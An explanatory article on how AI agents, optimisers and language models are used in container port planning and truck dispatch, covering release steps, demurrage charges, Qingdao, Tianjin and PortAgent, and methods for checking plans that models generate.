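# AI agents in port and container dispatch: how they work and how people oversee them

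## How an import container moves and who must act

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A language model is an AI model trained on text to read and write language and computer code. Container shipping companies use agents for office work that people have long done by email, telephone and web portal, such as reading arrival notices, booking truck slots and negotiating freight rates. Much of this work feeds into dispatch, the process of assigning a vehicle, time and route to a transport job and issuing the order to carry it out.

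Several organisations must each agree before an import container can leave a port. They keep separate records, and only the customs authority can order the others to act. Most of the work in moving the container is finding out who has not yet agreed, and why.

### The parties and their software

The cargo owner is the company waiting for the goods and appears in the shipping documents as the consignee. The shipping line carries the container across the ocean and usually owns it, so it also wants the empty container back. The terminal unloads the ship, stores the container and runs the gate. The customs authority decides whether the goods may enter the country. In the United States, this is Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Many cargo owners hire a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and paperwork, and a customs broker, who is licensed to file customs declarations for others.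 A drayage company supplies the truck. Drayage means trucking containers a short distance between a port or rail terminal and a nearby site.

Each party works mainly in its own software. A terminal uses a terminal operating system to record and direct its containers, cranes, vehicles and gates. Trucking companies and freight brokers keep their orders, dispatches and invoices in a transport management system, and forwarders often use something similar. Some ports also have a port community system, a shared platform where companies and authorities exchange data.

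How much a port community system controls varies from port to port. Transport Journal (2026) reported that a digital pickup right would become mandatory in Hamburg and Bremerhaven from the end of March 2026. The terminals check the right in real time, and a trucking company without one cannot book a slot. The Dutch platform Portbase mainly reports decisions that others make. According to Portbase's *Commercial release container status in the Secure Chain*, its screen used to turn green once the platform had registered the shipping line's release. Since December 2025 it has shown the release status recognised by the terminal, which is the one that counts at the gate.

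### From arrival notice to empty return

A container that leaves the port by truck usually goes through the following steps, though some overlap and the customs entry is often filed before the ship arrives.

| Step | Who decides | What passes | Where the record sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival notice | Shipping line | Notice to the consignee, forwarder or broker | Line's system; recipient's own system |
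| Customs entry | Customs authority | Entry form and invoice one way, release or hold the other | Customs system |
| Unloading | Terminal | Discharge message to the line | Terminal operating system |
| Commercial release | Shipping line | Release message to the terminal | Line's system; terminal operating system; port community system where one exists |
| Truck order | Cargo owner or forwarder | Delivery order to the drayage company | Transport management system |
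| Appointment | Terminal offers slots, drayage company picks one | Appointment number | Terminal's booking site and operating system |
| Pickup | Terminal, at the gate | Gate-out record | Terminal operating system |
| Delivery | Cargo owner | Proof of delivery, then word that the box is empty | Transport management system |
| Empty return | Shipping line names the place | Gate-in record | Terminal or depot system; line's system |

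The first step, the arrival notice, is already a weak point. The Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), an industry standards body, calls the notice a trigger for release and delivery, yet carriers typically email it as a PDF. Flavia Buso, who manages DCSA's documentation standards, writes that many notices go to unmonitored inboxes or get lost in spam filters. Staff must download each one, match it to a bill of lading (the line's receipt for the cargo and evidence of the contract to carry it) and load it into their own system by hand. Companies that scan the PDFs with character-recognition software report high error rates. DCSA has a reason to stress these problems because it is promoting a machine-readable replacement, but the work Buso describes is also what buyers of AI agents most often want to hand over.

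Customs entry can begin while the ship is still at sea. Under *Entry Process* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the importer or broker files Form 3461 or its electronic equivalent with a commercial invoice and evidence of the right to make entry. A bond securing the duties must normally be on file too. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may examine the goods or waive the examination. The fuller declaration, with the estimated duties, ordinarily follows within 10 working days of entry, so the container can leave before the importer pays. However, the regulation on cargo release, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, forbids release from customs custody until the port director grants a permit. CBP's *Entry Immediate Delivery Application and ACE Cargo Release* (2025) also describes Form 3461 as a delivery authorization that goes to the importing carrier.

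The line's own release is a commercial decision. It wants its freight paid and, if it issued an original bill of lading, it wants that document back. Maersk's *How can I submit my import container release instructions*, which seems to describe British practice, has the customer check before requesting a delivery order that the line has issued the waybill and submitted the manifest to customs, and that the customer has paid both the prepaid and the collect charges. "Delivery order" can refer to three different documents, and software that treats them as one will make mistakes. In Maersk's guide the customer requests a delivery order from the line, while in Hapag-Lloyd's *Detention and Demurrage Tariff Guide for the United States* (2026) the customer submits one to the line. In American drayage the term commonly means the instruction that a forwarder or broker sends to the trucker.

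After the drayage company has assigned a truck, collected the container and delivered it, the empty container must be returned, but the driver cannot assume it goes back to the terminal it came from. At Pier 400, a large container terminal in Los Angeles, APM Terminals updates daily which empties it will accept and tells truckers to check the return location with the shipping line.

### What must hold before a truck can collect the box

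A truck can leave with the container only when all of these conditions hold at the same moment:

- The terminal has discharged the box and can reach it in the yard.
- The shipping line has released it.
- Customs has cleared it, and no other authority has placed a hold on it.
- The responsible party has paid the charges due.
- The drayage company holds a valid appointment.
- A suitable truck and a chassis (the wheeled frame that carries the container) are available.

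APM Terminals' lookup page, *Import Availability Results*, covers most of the list, with fields for discharge date, yard location, freight, customs, holds, demurrage and appointment. It leaves out the truck and chassis, which the drayage company is responsible for, so a dispatcher has to combine the terminal's record with the company's own.

Different charges on a container go to different payees. From 1 August 2026 the terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach collect a Traffic Mitigation Fee of $81.26 on a non-exempt 40-foot box, according to PierPass' *TMF at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to Increase 4.77%* (2026). The ports add a clean-truck charge of $10 per twenty-foot unit, or $20 for the same box. Zero-emission trucks are exempt from this charge, as are certain registered low-emission trucks until the end of 2027, according to the Port of Los Angeles' *Clean Truck Program Overview*,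 so nobody can be sure the charge is due until someone has chosen the truck. The port tariffs require the cargo owner or an authorised agent, not the trucker, to pay it, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *New cargo fee at LA ports aims to spur use of clean*.

According to APM Terminals' *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated guide to the Pier 400 booking site, a trucking company cannot book an import pickup until the container is off the ship. The site checks each request against the terminal operating system and marks it "confirmed", "tentative" or "invalid". "Confirmed" means the appointment is good, "tentative" means someone must resolve a problem or the driver will get a trouble ticket at the gate, and "invalid" means there is no appointment. Each booking requires the truck's licence plate. Import slots last an hour, with 30 minutes' grace on either side,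 and the terminal turns away drivers who arrive outside that window. A company that misses its slot must book again.

The conditions can also stop being met. A new customs hold undoes a clearance. A box that stays past its free period starts to accrue demurrage, which Maersk's *Shipping to and from United States of America* requires to be paid before release. A late document can therefore create a second obstacle by delaying the box past its free period, so checking each condition once, in order, is not enough.

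### Free time, demurrage and detention

Free time is the period in which a customer may leave a container at the terminal, or keep it outside, without extra charge. DCSA defines demurrage as the shipping line's charge for a container that stays inside the terminal beyond free time, and detention as its charge for one kept outside beyond free time. Americans often call detention "per diem". Terminals may bill storage separately, and a customer can owe both storage and demurrage for the same days.

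Suppose a Maersk ship discharges a 40-foot dry container at Los Angeles on the afternoon of Monday 19 October 2026. The forwarder overlooks the arrival notice, the broker files the entry late, and the truck collects the container on Tuesday 27 October. The cargo owner unloads slowly, and the empty container goes back on Monday 2 November. Two Maersk tariffs, *US import demurrage tariff effective 01 Jan 2026* and *US import detention tariff effective 01 Jan 2026*, set the charges, and each allows four free days.

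| Dates in 2026 | Where the box is | How the tariff counts | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 20 to Fri 23 October | Terminal | Demurrage days 1 to 4, free | $0 |
| Sat 24 to Tue 27 October | Terminal, leaves Tuesday | Demurrage days 5 to 8, $300 each | $1,200 |
| Tue 27 to Fri 30 October | With the cargo owner | Detention days 1 to 4, free | $0 |
| Sat 31 October to Mon 2 November | With the cargo owner, returns Monday | Detention days 5 to 7, $210 each | $630 |

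The total is $1,830, before any storage or port fees. At Los Angeles the clock starts at the first 3:00 a.m. after discharge, which here is on Tuesday. Free days are working days, but once they run out the line charges for every calendar day, even when the terminal is closed, so both weekends are charged. Maersk's *Customer advisory for NAM USA demurrage detention tariff update* (2024) introduced this calendar-day charging in August 2024. Rates also rise with time. Demurrage is $345 a day from day 9 and $395 from day 14. Maersk's *Changes to US detention demurrage tariff* (2025) announced the detention rate increase that had just taken effect, which added $10 a day and left free time unchanged. A contract or spot booking may set other terms.

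An importer can meet the customs deadline and still owe these charges. The law allows 15 calendar days after landing to make entry, in this case until 3 November. An importer who filed on that day and collected the container the same afternoon would owe $3,715 in demurrage.

The rules for working out the last free day differ by shipping line and even by container. If a terminal closes because too few appointments were booked, Maersk counts the day as a working day for a customer who could have booked and chose not to, but not for one who had an appointment. Hapag-Lloyd does not charge for unplanned closures after free time has expired, but it does charge for holidays announced at the start of the year. It also stops counting days during a customs hold that is not the customer's fault, although the terminal may keep charging for storage.

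Regulators can also reject charges made under a tariff. The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which regulates ocean carriers in the United States, found that the shipping line Evergreen acted unreasonably in charging a trucker detention for a three-day port closure, because the trucker had no practical way to return the equipment beforehand. The FMC reports that an appeals court upheld the finding in 2026 and affirmed that such charges must encourage freight to move. The cargo owner in the example would have a weaker case against charges for the weekend of 31 October, because it had had the container since Tuesday.

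Disputes over demurrage and detention charges depend on records. eCFR's *Demurrage and Detention* requires the carrier or terminal to issue its invoice within 30 calendar days of the last charge and to include the free-time dates, the rate and why the recipient is liable. If a required item is missing, the recipient owes nothing. In September 2025, a court struck out the section limiting who may receive an invoice, according to FMC's *U.S. Court of Appeals Issues Decision in Case on Demurrage and Detention*, so checking that the right company was billed is again part of the job. A customer who blames a lack of pickup appointments must send Maersk a time-stamped screenshot for each day from the start of free time until collection, showing no slots on any shift. Few people remember to take these screenshots in time, but a simple scheduled program could take them.

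### Rules, optimisers and agents

That screenshot program would not be an AI agent, and the difference matters when judging what any product can do. Fixed rules and robotic equipment respond to set conditions in set ways. Pier 400's booking site cancels any appointment that still lacks required information 30 minutes before the slot, whatever the reason. Similarly, an automated crane performs a defined movement when the terminal operating system issues a job. Such automation is predictable, but it fails in situations its designers did not anticipate.

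An optimiser is software that searches for the best plan for a stated objective within fixed constraints. A terminal might use one to decide which crane fetches which box next, to cut truck waiting time. It can compare far more combinations than a human planner could, but it does not check whether the objective is the right one, and it produces bad plans when a container's recorded position is wrong.

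An AI agent chooses each step as it goes, without a programmer having set the sequence. Given an emailed arrival notice, it might extract the container number, compare it with the bill of lading, look up the terminal's page, find a customs hold, write to the broker and try again the next morning. This suits it to exceptions, which are jobs that need a decision outside the routine. It can also misread the notice or book a slot that nobody wanted.

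The literature does not separate these categories clearly. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Embedding AI in Port and Terminal Operations* divides the field into predictive, generative, agentic and embodied AI, and under the agentic heading it mentions terminal operating systems that allocate equipment and yard space. Many of these systems use rules or optimisers and contain no language model. Real installations often combine the kinds: an agent collects the orders, an optimiser assigns the trucks, and a fixed rule outside the language model, known as a guardrail, blocks any booking for a box under a customs hold. A terminal's long experience with automated cranes does not show that an agent will book the right truck.

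"End to end" ought to mean that software handles the job from the arrival notice to the return of the empty container and the last disputed invoice, including exceptions. Even such software could not make every decision, because the government grants the customs permit and the shipping line grants the commercial release. An agent working for a forwarder can only request them, watch for them and follow up. The connections between systems are also incomplete. In its 2026 roadmap, DCSA acknowledged that import cargo release had no standards for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and planned to start studying the problem in June. Most products cover only part of the route. A terminal's planning software generally stops at the gate, while an agent sold to a drayage company typically starts with the delivery order and depends on other companies' systems for the earlier steps.

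## Planning berths, stowage and vehicle moves inside the terminal

A drayage company can book an import pickup only once the container is off the ship, and unloading it takes three plans. The berth plan gives each ship a stretch of quay, a start time and a number of cranes. The stowage plan gives each container its position on a ship. The vehicle plan gives each terminal vehicle, driven or driverless, a job and a route between quay and yard. Terminals have long used optimisers for parts of this work, but language models are newer. In the best-documented case, the model only formulates the planning problem, and an optimiser solves it.

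### Why one late ship upsets all three plans

Xu, Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment*, put the berth problem in a standard form. For every ship the planner chooses a position on the quay, a start time and the cranes that work on it in each period. If *a* is the time a ship arrives and *d* the time work on it ends, the aim is to

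minimise Σ (d − a), summed over all ships,

which is the total time ships spend in port. Work cannot start before the ship arrives or outside its tidal window. Any two ships must lie apart along the quay or follow one another in time. A crane serves one ship at a time and keeps a safe distance from the next crane, and the cranes on a ship must together supply enough moves for its whole workload. The number of cranes therefore decides how long a ship stays, and the length of its stay decides when the next ship can berth.

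Suppose a ship needs 3,600 crane moves and has four cranes that each make 30 moves an hour, so the work takes 30 hours. It is due to start at 06:00 on Monday and finish at noon on Tuesday, and a second ship is due to take over the berth and cranes at 14:00 that day. If the first ship arrives ten hours late, it finishes at 22:00 on Tuesday and the second ship waits eight hours. The planner could borrow two cranes from a neighbouring ship, which in theory would cut the work to 20 hours and free the berth on time, but would slow work on the neighbouring ship.

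The stowage plan determines whether the borrowed cranes help. *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes each slot on a ship by three coordinates: the bay along the ship's length, the row across its width and the tier in height. The planner picks a container for each slot under rules about where 20-foot and 40-foot containers may go, the state of the hatch covers, the loading order and the distribution of weight. If the chosen container is under others in the yard, a crane has to move those first. The loaded ship must not lean to one side or touch the bottom, and it must be stable enough to right itself.

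*AI2STOW* (2025) adds that the crane with the most work, known as the long crane, determines how long the ship stays. Dividing the total number of moves by the long crane's moves gives the crane intensity, an upper limit on how many cranes can work in parallel without idling. If the long crane in the example has 900 of the 3,600 moves and cannot share them, the crane intensity is 4. Two more cranes would be idle part of the time, and the ship would still need 30 hours unless someone changes the stowage plan to spread the work.

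The change then affects the vehicles. If the second ship moves to a free berth further along, its export boxes are still in the yard behind the old berth, so trips get longer and traffic shifts to other lanes. Small timing errors matter because, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PortAgent*, vehicles that arrive early queue at the crane and a late one leaves it idle.

Optimisers can prepare for some of this by scoring each candidate plan under a range of late arrivals and slow cranes instead of one expected timetable. Xu and colleagues warn that a schedule that performs well under the expected timetable may become fragile in use. Exact methods often become too slow for large or changing problems, so many researchers use metaheuristics, general search methods that accept a good plan without proving that it is the best. One common type keeps a population of candidate plans, varies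 them, repairs those that break a rule and retains the better ones. Xu and colleagues also note that many studies rely on proprietary data from particular terminals, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Qingdao's berth and stowage agents

At Qingdao, one of the world's largest ports, planners used to redo the berth plan by hand whenever a ship's schedule changed. *沿着口岸看外贸* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster CCTV's website (央视网), says that a plan covering 10 to 14 days took two hours, and that the worst days required more than ten revisions. Ten complete revisions would take 20 hours, so a fast program is more useful for revisions than for the day's first plan.

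The port now has what it calls an agent for this task. *AI“入港”，山东港口青岛港向智而行* (宋, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a dispatcher producing a plan in about 90 seconds. The program weighs 132 factors under more than 180 business rules. 央视网 showed a run that took 125 seconds, and lists draught, water depth at the berth, tides and handling speed among the factors. The planner generates the plan in two steps, drags ships on the screen to adjust it, and then issues it. Issuing the plan works as an approval gate, where an agent's action waits until a person accepts it.

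These berth figures may not apply to container ships. CCTV's *工业大模型驱动产业变革AI为2.4万标箱巨轮“排座位”AI改写港口作业模式* (2026) reports that the plan with more than 180 rules and 132 factors is for a dry-bulk terminal, where ships carry loose cargo such as ore. It also reports that the terminal's handling capacity rose by 10% and its energy costs fell by 8%, but neither figure is a sound basis for a container quay forecast.

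According to 宋, the stowage agent plans a ship with room for 24,000 twenty-foot containers in under 5 minutes, a job that took an experienced planner 3 to 5 hours. The plan has to satisfy more than 300 hard constraints covering the ship's stability, the position of containers in the yard, the loading order and the number of extra lifts. The port puts the gain in efficiency at 263 times, but going from 3 to 5 hours down to 5 minutes is a gain of 36 to 60 times. CCTV reports a gain of more than 300 times, compared with two or three people working for eight hours. That would be 16 to 24 hours of work in total, or 192 to 288 times five minutes, so both of the large multiples probably count total hours worked rather than the wait for a plan. The gain of 36 to 60 times is the better guide to how soon a revised plan is ready.

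All these numbers come from the port, through journalists who visited it. The reports do not give the number of ships compared or explain how the manual and automatic plans differed in quality. The closest measure of quality is a 15% fall in the rate of extra lifts, which CCTV reported without giving the period or the starting rate. That figure deserves more attention than the multiples, because a plan made in five minutes that stacks boxes in the wrong order would waste more crane time than it saved in planners' time.

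It is also unclear how much of the planning a language model does. Qingdao's agents run on the port's own large model, Xinggang, which layers an industry model, specialised models and applications on a general base. 宋 writes that the stowage agent draws on more than a thousand rules and tens of millions of past records, and went through 500 rounds of iterative search. That description fits an optimiser with learned parts at least as well as it fits a language model choosing actions. The port expects others to be able to adopt the system by adjusting only the business rules. Another terminal would have to test that, because terminals differ in more than their rules.

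### How Tianjin cut its empty runs

The Second Container Terminal at Tianjin Port moves containers with nearly a hundred driverless vehicles, which the port calls artificial intelligence robots of transportation, or ARTs. *Robots learn from old hands at Tianjin Port* (Liu, 2026) describes how Cheng Weidong, a veteran of the port's trailer team, worked with engineers to turn drivers' habits into turning angles, braking distances and speeds. The vehicles plan their own routes, avoid obstacles, and leave the fleet to recharge when their batteries fall below 30%.

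A vehicle that takes an export box to the ship and returns empty wastes half its trip. In late 2025 a team at the terminal began working on having vehicles pick up an import box for the way back. They wanted the system to prioritize the most urgent job and choose the quickest option. According to 刘 and 梁 (2026), in *天津港：智能运输机器人跑出新效率*, the first obstacle was predicting trip times. The original algorithm was too crude, and its errors kept vehicles from reaching the next crane at the right moment. The team combined the terminal's road network with a high-definition map, repeatedly reworked the time predictions and used past data to simulate more than a hundred operating situations. They finished the new version in April 2026 and tried it on real ships over the May holiday.

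On the day the ship *Changzheng* was at berth, 29% of the vehicles' round trips carried a box both ways, and equipment utilisation rose by 19.8%. If each vehicle carries one box at a time, 100 round trips at that rate move 129 boxes, compared with 100 if every vehicle travels one way empty. The port's figures cover only that day and don't include how many double loads the old algorithm produced. A ship with many boxes to load and unload at the same time also offers more chances to pair trips than one that only unloads.

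People rewrote a conventional dispatch program and spent much of the effort on travel times and trials with live ships. Nothing in the account suggests that a language model wrote the algorithm or chose the jobs. The program also had to account for vehicles getting in each other's way. *（活力中国调研行）探访全球首个“智慧零碳”码头* (王 and 王, 2026) reports that a vehicle sometimes waits for the one ahead to finish under a crane, because passing it too early would block the lanes. The shortest route for one vehicle can therefore be a poor choice for the fleet.

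### PortAgent: a language model that writes the dispatch program

Programs of this kind are hard to transfer between terminals. Road layouts, fleets and local rules differ, so a specialist usually has to rewrite the mathematics and the code. PortAgent, published in December 2025, is an attempt to use a language model for that rewriting. Hu and colleagues give the system three files: the road network, the vehicles and their tasks, and the local requirements in ordinary language. One of the test requirements is "That road between node 6 and node 7 can't be used today."

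1. **Retriever.** It searches a knowledge base for standard pieces of a dispatch model, such as definitions of variables and constraints, and for example programs that specialists have written. It adds the closest matches to the language model's instructions.
2. **Modeller.** It writes out a mathematical plan in words. For the closed road, it should remove the segments from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 6 from the network.
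3. **Coder.** It turns that plan into a Python program, following the structure of the example. The program passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which finds the routes.
4. **Debugger.** It first checks the structure of the code without running it, then runs it in an isolated environment and collects any error message.
5. **Correction loop.** If there is an error, the debugger works out a likely cause and writes an instruction for the modeller and the coder, who try again. The system allows three rounds. When it solves a case, it adds the case to the knowledge base.

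The four "experts" are one language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given four different sets of instructions. Splitting the work this way keeps each task short but does not provide a second opinion.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on path planning, in which each vehicle already has its task and needs only a route. The road network consists of nodes, which are locations, and one-way segments between them. The objective is to

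minimise Z = Σ d(i,j) · x(v,i,j), summed over all vehicles v and segments (i,j).

Here d(i,j) is the length of the segment from node i to node j. The variable x(v,i,j) equals 1 if vehicle v uses that segment and 0 if it does not. A second condition, called flow balance, makes the chosen segments join up. For every vehicle v and every node i,

Σ x(v,i,j) − Σ x(v,j,i) = b(v,i).

The first sum counts the segments on which the vehicle leaves node i, and the second counts those on which it enters. The value of b(v,i) is 1 at the vehicle's starting node, −1 at its destination and 0 at all other nodes. If vehicle 4 travels from node 2 through node 5 to node 7, it leaves node 2 once, enters and leaves node 5 once, and enters node 7 once, so the equation holds at all three.

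The program handles local requirements as extra conditions. If vehicle 4 is too tall for the bridge between nodes 5 and 6, the program sets x(4,5,6) and x(4,6,5) to 0. Under the third test requirement, a task with dangerous goods must follow a fixed stretch from node 6 to node 10 and then to node 11.

### What the test measured

Hu and colleagues tested the three requirements on a network with 30 vehicles and 20 nodes: a closed road, a road forbidden to one vehicle and a fixed stretch for dangerous goods. For each requirement, they drew five random sets of starting points and destinations and used three wordings, as a technician, an engineer or a scientist might put it. A human expert wrote a reference program for each of the 45 resulting instances. An answer counted as correct if its total, Z, matched the reference program's within a small tolerance.

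All 45 programs ran, and 42 gave the correct total. The average time from request to solution was 83 seconds. The comparison figure for a specialist, "several hours to several days", is a general estimate, not a timing from the experiment, and covers only writing the program. Tianjin's team needed months because it had to predict travel times and test the result on working ships, whereas PortAgent takes the road data as given. The paper calls Z the total travel time, but the formula adds up distances, which is equivalent only if every vehicle drives at the same constant speed.

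Removing parts of the system shows what each contributes. This comparison used the engineer's wording, and the percentages correspond to the following counts out of 15.

| Version | Programs that ran | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15 | 14 |
| Without the retriever's knowledge base | 6 | 4 |
| Without the correction loop | 5 | 5 |

Without the loop, every program that ran was correct. The loop turned ten crashing programs into running ones, nine of which were correct. It could not detect the incorrect one because that program produced no error message.

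In all three failures among the 45, too, the program ran without errors but returned a wrong plan. In one, the model treated the fixed stretch for dangerous goods as the vehicle's entire route, when the vehicle only had to pass along it as part of its route. Hu and colleagues call these failures misinterpretations and acknowledge that the system cannot correct them by itself. In daily use, there would be no reference program to check the plans against. A misread case could enter the knowledge base as a solved one and serve as an example for later requests.

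The test problem is also much easier than real dispatch. No condition in the base model mentions more than one vehicle, and neither do the three added requirements. The problem therefore splits into 30 separate searches for a shortest route, each of which a route-finding program could do alone. With 30 vehicles and 20 nodes, at least two vehicles must start at the same node, and the model permits this because it contains no rule against two vehicles being in one place. A rule that does link them needs the time of each move. If x(v,i,j,t) is 1 when vehicle v is on a segment during period t, a single-lane segment requires

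Σ x(v,i,j,t) ≤ 1, summed over all vehicles v, for each period t.

With that condition, one vehicle's route affects the others, as it does under Tianjin's cranes, and the problem becomes far harder to write and solve. PortAgent might manage it, especially with a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025, but the 42 correct answers don't show whether it could.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that the user's expertise makes no difference and that the system removes the need for specialists. The technician's wording led to 13 correct answers out of 15, the engineer's to 14 and the scientist's to 15. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if wording had no effect, gave a *p*-value of 0.34, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data therefore do not show a difference, but one could still exist. With 13 successes in 15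 tries, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so the technician's wording could be much less reliable than the results suggest. The expected number of failures is also only one per group, too few for the test's *p*-value to be reliable.

The researchers wrote nine sentences, one for each combination of requirement and style, and reused each with five sets of routes. No technicians took part. The most formal wording did best, which fits the researchers' explanation that vague language makes misreading more likely. Specialists were still involved, since they wrote the example programs in the knowledge base.

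### Checking a plan that runs without errors

Programs that run but are wrong are a general problem when language models write code for optimisers. *SemOPT* (2026) separates syntactic errors, where the code fails or the optimiser finds no possible solution, from semantic errors, where the code returns an answer to a different problem. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that sending error messages back to the model addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. In one test with problems that combine several requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced programs that the optimiser could solve in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% were correct. PortAgent did far better on a narrower task when given a worked example, but its remaining errors are of the same kind.

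An effective check has to observe the outcome through a different code path from the one that generated it, as *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes. PortAgent's debugger does not do this, because it relies on the generated program to report its own failure. An independent constraint checker would compare the finished routes with the terminal's own records of closed roads, vehicle heights and tasks, without using the program that generated the routes.

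The dangerous-goods rule shows why this is useful. A program might force the vehicle onto the segments from 6 to 10 and from 10 to 11. Flow balance would still allow a wrong answer, in which the vehicle takes the shortest route to its destination while a separate closed loop passes through 6, 10 and 11. Flow balances at every node, so the optimiser reports success. A checker that follows the route from the starting node would find that the vehicle never reaches node 6.

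Comparing totals can miss such faults even when a reference exists. If none of the 30 shortest routes uses the road between nodes 6 and 7, a program that ignores the road's closure still gives the right total. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026), which deals with vehicle routing, therefore tests the rules directly. The generated model must accept a plan known to be valid and reject plans that each break one constraint. In a test for PortAgent's failure, the vehicle in the valid plan would reach node 6 from elsewhere and continue beyond node 11. A model that had mistaken the fixed stretch for the whole route would reject this plan, revealing the error.

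*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a way to check a model without knowing the correct answer to the problem. The method changes a number in the problem and checks whether the result changes in a logically possible direction. For example, lengthening a road can never shorten the best total route, and adding capacity can never make the best plan worse. A model that breaks such a rule is certainly wrong. In tests on textbook-style problems, the method flagged no correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. It can miss a unit error, such as one cost entered in cents among others in dollars, if there is no comparable item to swap it with.

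Unlike a list of rules, a simulator models how a plan unfolds over time. It moves vehicles through the plan with realistic speeds and crane delays, so it can reveal queues, blocked lanes and idle cranes. For a berth plan, it could delay one ship by ten hours and show which others would have to wait. Its results depend on accurate travel times, so Tianjin's team had to correct those first.

| Fault | Debugger reading error messages | Constraint checker | Simulator |
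|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | Catches it | Has no plan to check | Has no plan to run |
| Route uses a closed road | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if its map shows the closure |
| Two vehicles need one lane at once | Misses it | Catches it if the plan includes times | Catches it |
| Trips take longer than the plan assumes | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if its travel times are realistic |
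| Language model misread the request | Misses it | Misses it if its rule comes from the same reading | Misses it if its rule comes from the same reading |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Suppose a planner reports that vehicle 14 is too tall for the bridge and the language model records vehicle 4. The optimiser keeps vehicle 4 off the bridge, a checker working from the same record confirms that it stayed off, and vehicle 14 drives towards the bridge. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a related case, in which the mathematics and the code agree because both omit the same requirement from the original text. Li and Hai met the problem in experiments where a language model had to label what each number meant. Of the alarms raised against programs whose answers were correct, only 23.2% pointed to a real structural defect, and most of the others came from wrong labels.

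*Opt-Verifier* (2026) finds that incorrect models often omit essential constraints that the description does not state. For example, someone reporting a closed road would not add that two vehicles cannot occupy the same spot. A terminal can write such permanent rules into the checker once, by hand, and can take vehicle heights and berth depths from its equipment and harbour records instead of from the request. A closure phoned in that morning may have no such record, which leaves the person who reported it as the only independent source. The system can then show the planner how it interpreted the request, along with a route that the new rule forbids, before it sends any vehicle.

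## Turning a delivery order into a truck dispatch

A drayage company's work on an import container starts with the delivery order, which in American usage is an instruction to the trucker. If the order arrives as an emailed PDF, a clerk would type it into the transport management system, check the terminal's website until the container is available, book a slot and assign the job to a driver. An AI agent can follow the same steps, calling a software tool at each one and updating a record.

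### Ten steps from the order to the invoice

| Step | Input | Tool called | Record changed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | Email and attachment | Mailbox and document reader | Log of incoming orders | Treats a revised order as a new one |
| 2. Extract the fields | Text or image of the order | Extraction service | Draft order | Puts a real value in the wrong field |
| 3. Match to existing records | Draft order | Search in the transport management system | New or updated order | Picks the wrong customer or container |
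| 4. Watch for release | Container number | Terminal's lookup page or port community system | Availability status | Relies on a status that has since changed |
| 5. Book an appointment | Available box, truck's licence plate | Terminal's booking site | Appointment | Books twice, or books a slot no truck can meet |
| 6. Assign driver and chassis | Open jobs, trucks, hours left, chassis | Optimiser or dispatch board | Dispatch plan | Chooses an unsuitable driver or chassis |
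| 7. Send the order | Dispatch plan | Driver app or message | Order and driver's acceptance | Driver follows an older version |
| 8. Confirm the gate move | Terminal's gate-out record | Terminal's system | Pickup time and job status | Treats the appointment as proof of pickup |
| 9. Arrange the empty return | Word that the box is empty, line's return instructions | Line's or terminal's return page | Return job | Sends the box to a place that no longer accepts it |
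| 10. Prepare the invoice | Proof of delivery, times, agreed rates | Billing part of the transport management system | Draft invoice | Omits a charge or bills the wrong company |

Like PortAgent's wrong plans, most of the failures in the last column produce no error message. The booking site accepts a slot for the wrong container as long as that container is available.

The steps also depend on each other in ways the numbering doesn't show. Pier 400 requires a licence plate with each booking, so the company has to choose a truck, at least provisionally, before step 5. The agent should also repeat step 4 just before the driver sets off, in case a new customs hold has undone the release.

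If the terminal's site stops responding after the agent requests an appointment, the agent cannot tell whether the booking went through. Submitting the request again may create a second appointment. It is safer for the agent to look up existing appointments for that container first and try again only if it finds none.

### How accurately software reads shipping documents

Quite recently, AI accuracy on shipping documents was still too low for a dispatcher to rely on. In *Divide, Optimize, Merge*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could find the transport reference number in 219 real shipping invoices. It returned exactly the right number in 36.3% of them. Accuracy rose to only 64.8% after an automated procedure rewrote the model's instructions using 48 other invoices.

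*OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the software company SAP and Stanford University, tested a wider set of fields on business documents in several languages, many with complicated tables. The best result on supply-chain documents was an F1 score of 87.3%, which Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved from page images alone. F1 combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of expected values that the software found. When the model received only the text from a separate character-recognition program, it scored 78.4%. Clearer instructions and field descriptions raised the image-only score to 89.1%. The models in this test are now old, but the improvement required no extra hardware or training, and a drayage company can write better descriptions for its own order forms.

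Newer systems do better. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in June and July 2026. The best overall F1 score was 95.6%. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 scored 99.0% on 20 supply-chain documents, which included invoices, receipts and rate cards. The highest score on government documents, which included US customs form 7501, was 93.4%. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose product came first overall, though the 99.0% score came from a competitor's product. Twenty supply-chain documents are too few to rank the leading systems with confidence.

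Accuracy drops sharply on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty, mainly because systems that read a long document in one pass leave out entire records. This should be less of a problem for delivery orders, which are usually short, but the same software may miss entries in a long cargo list.

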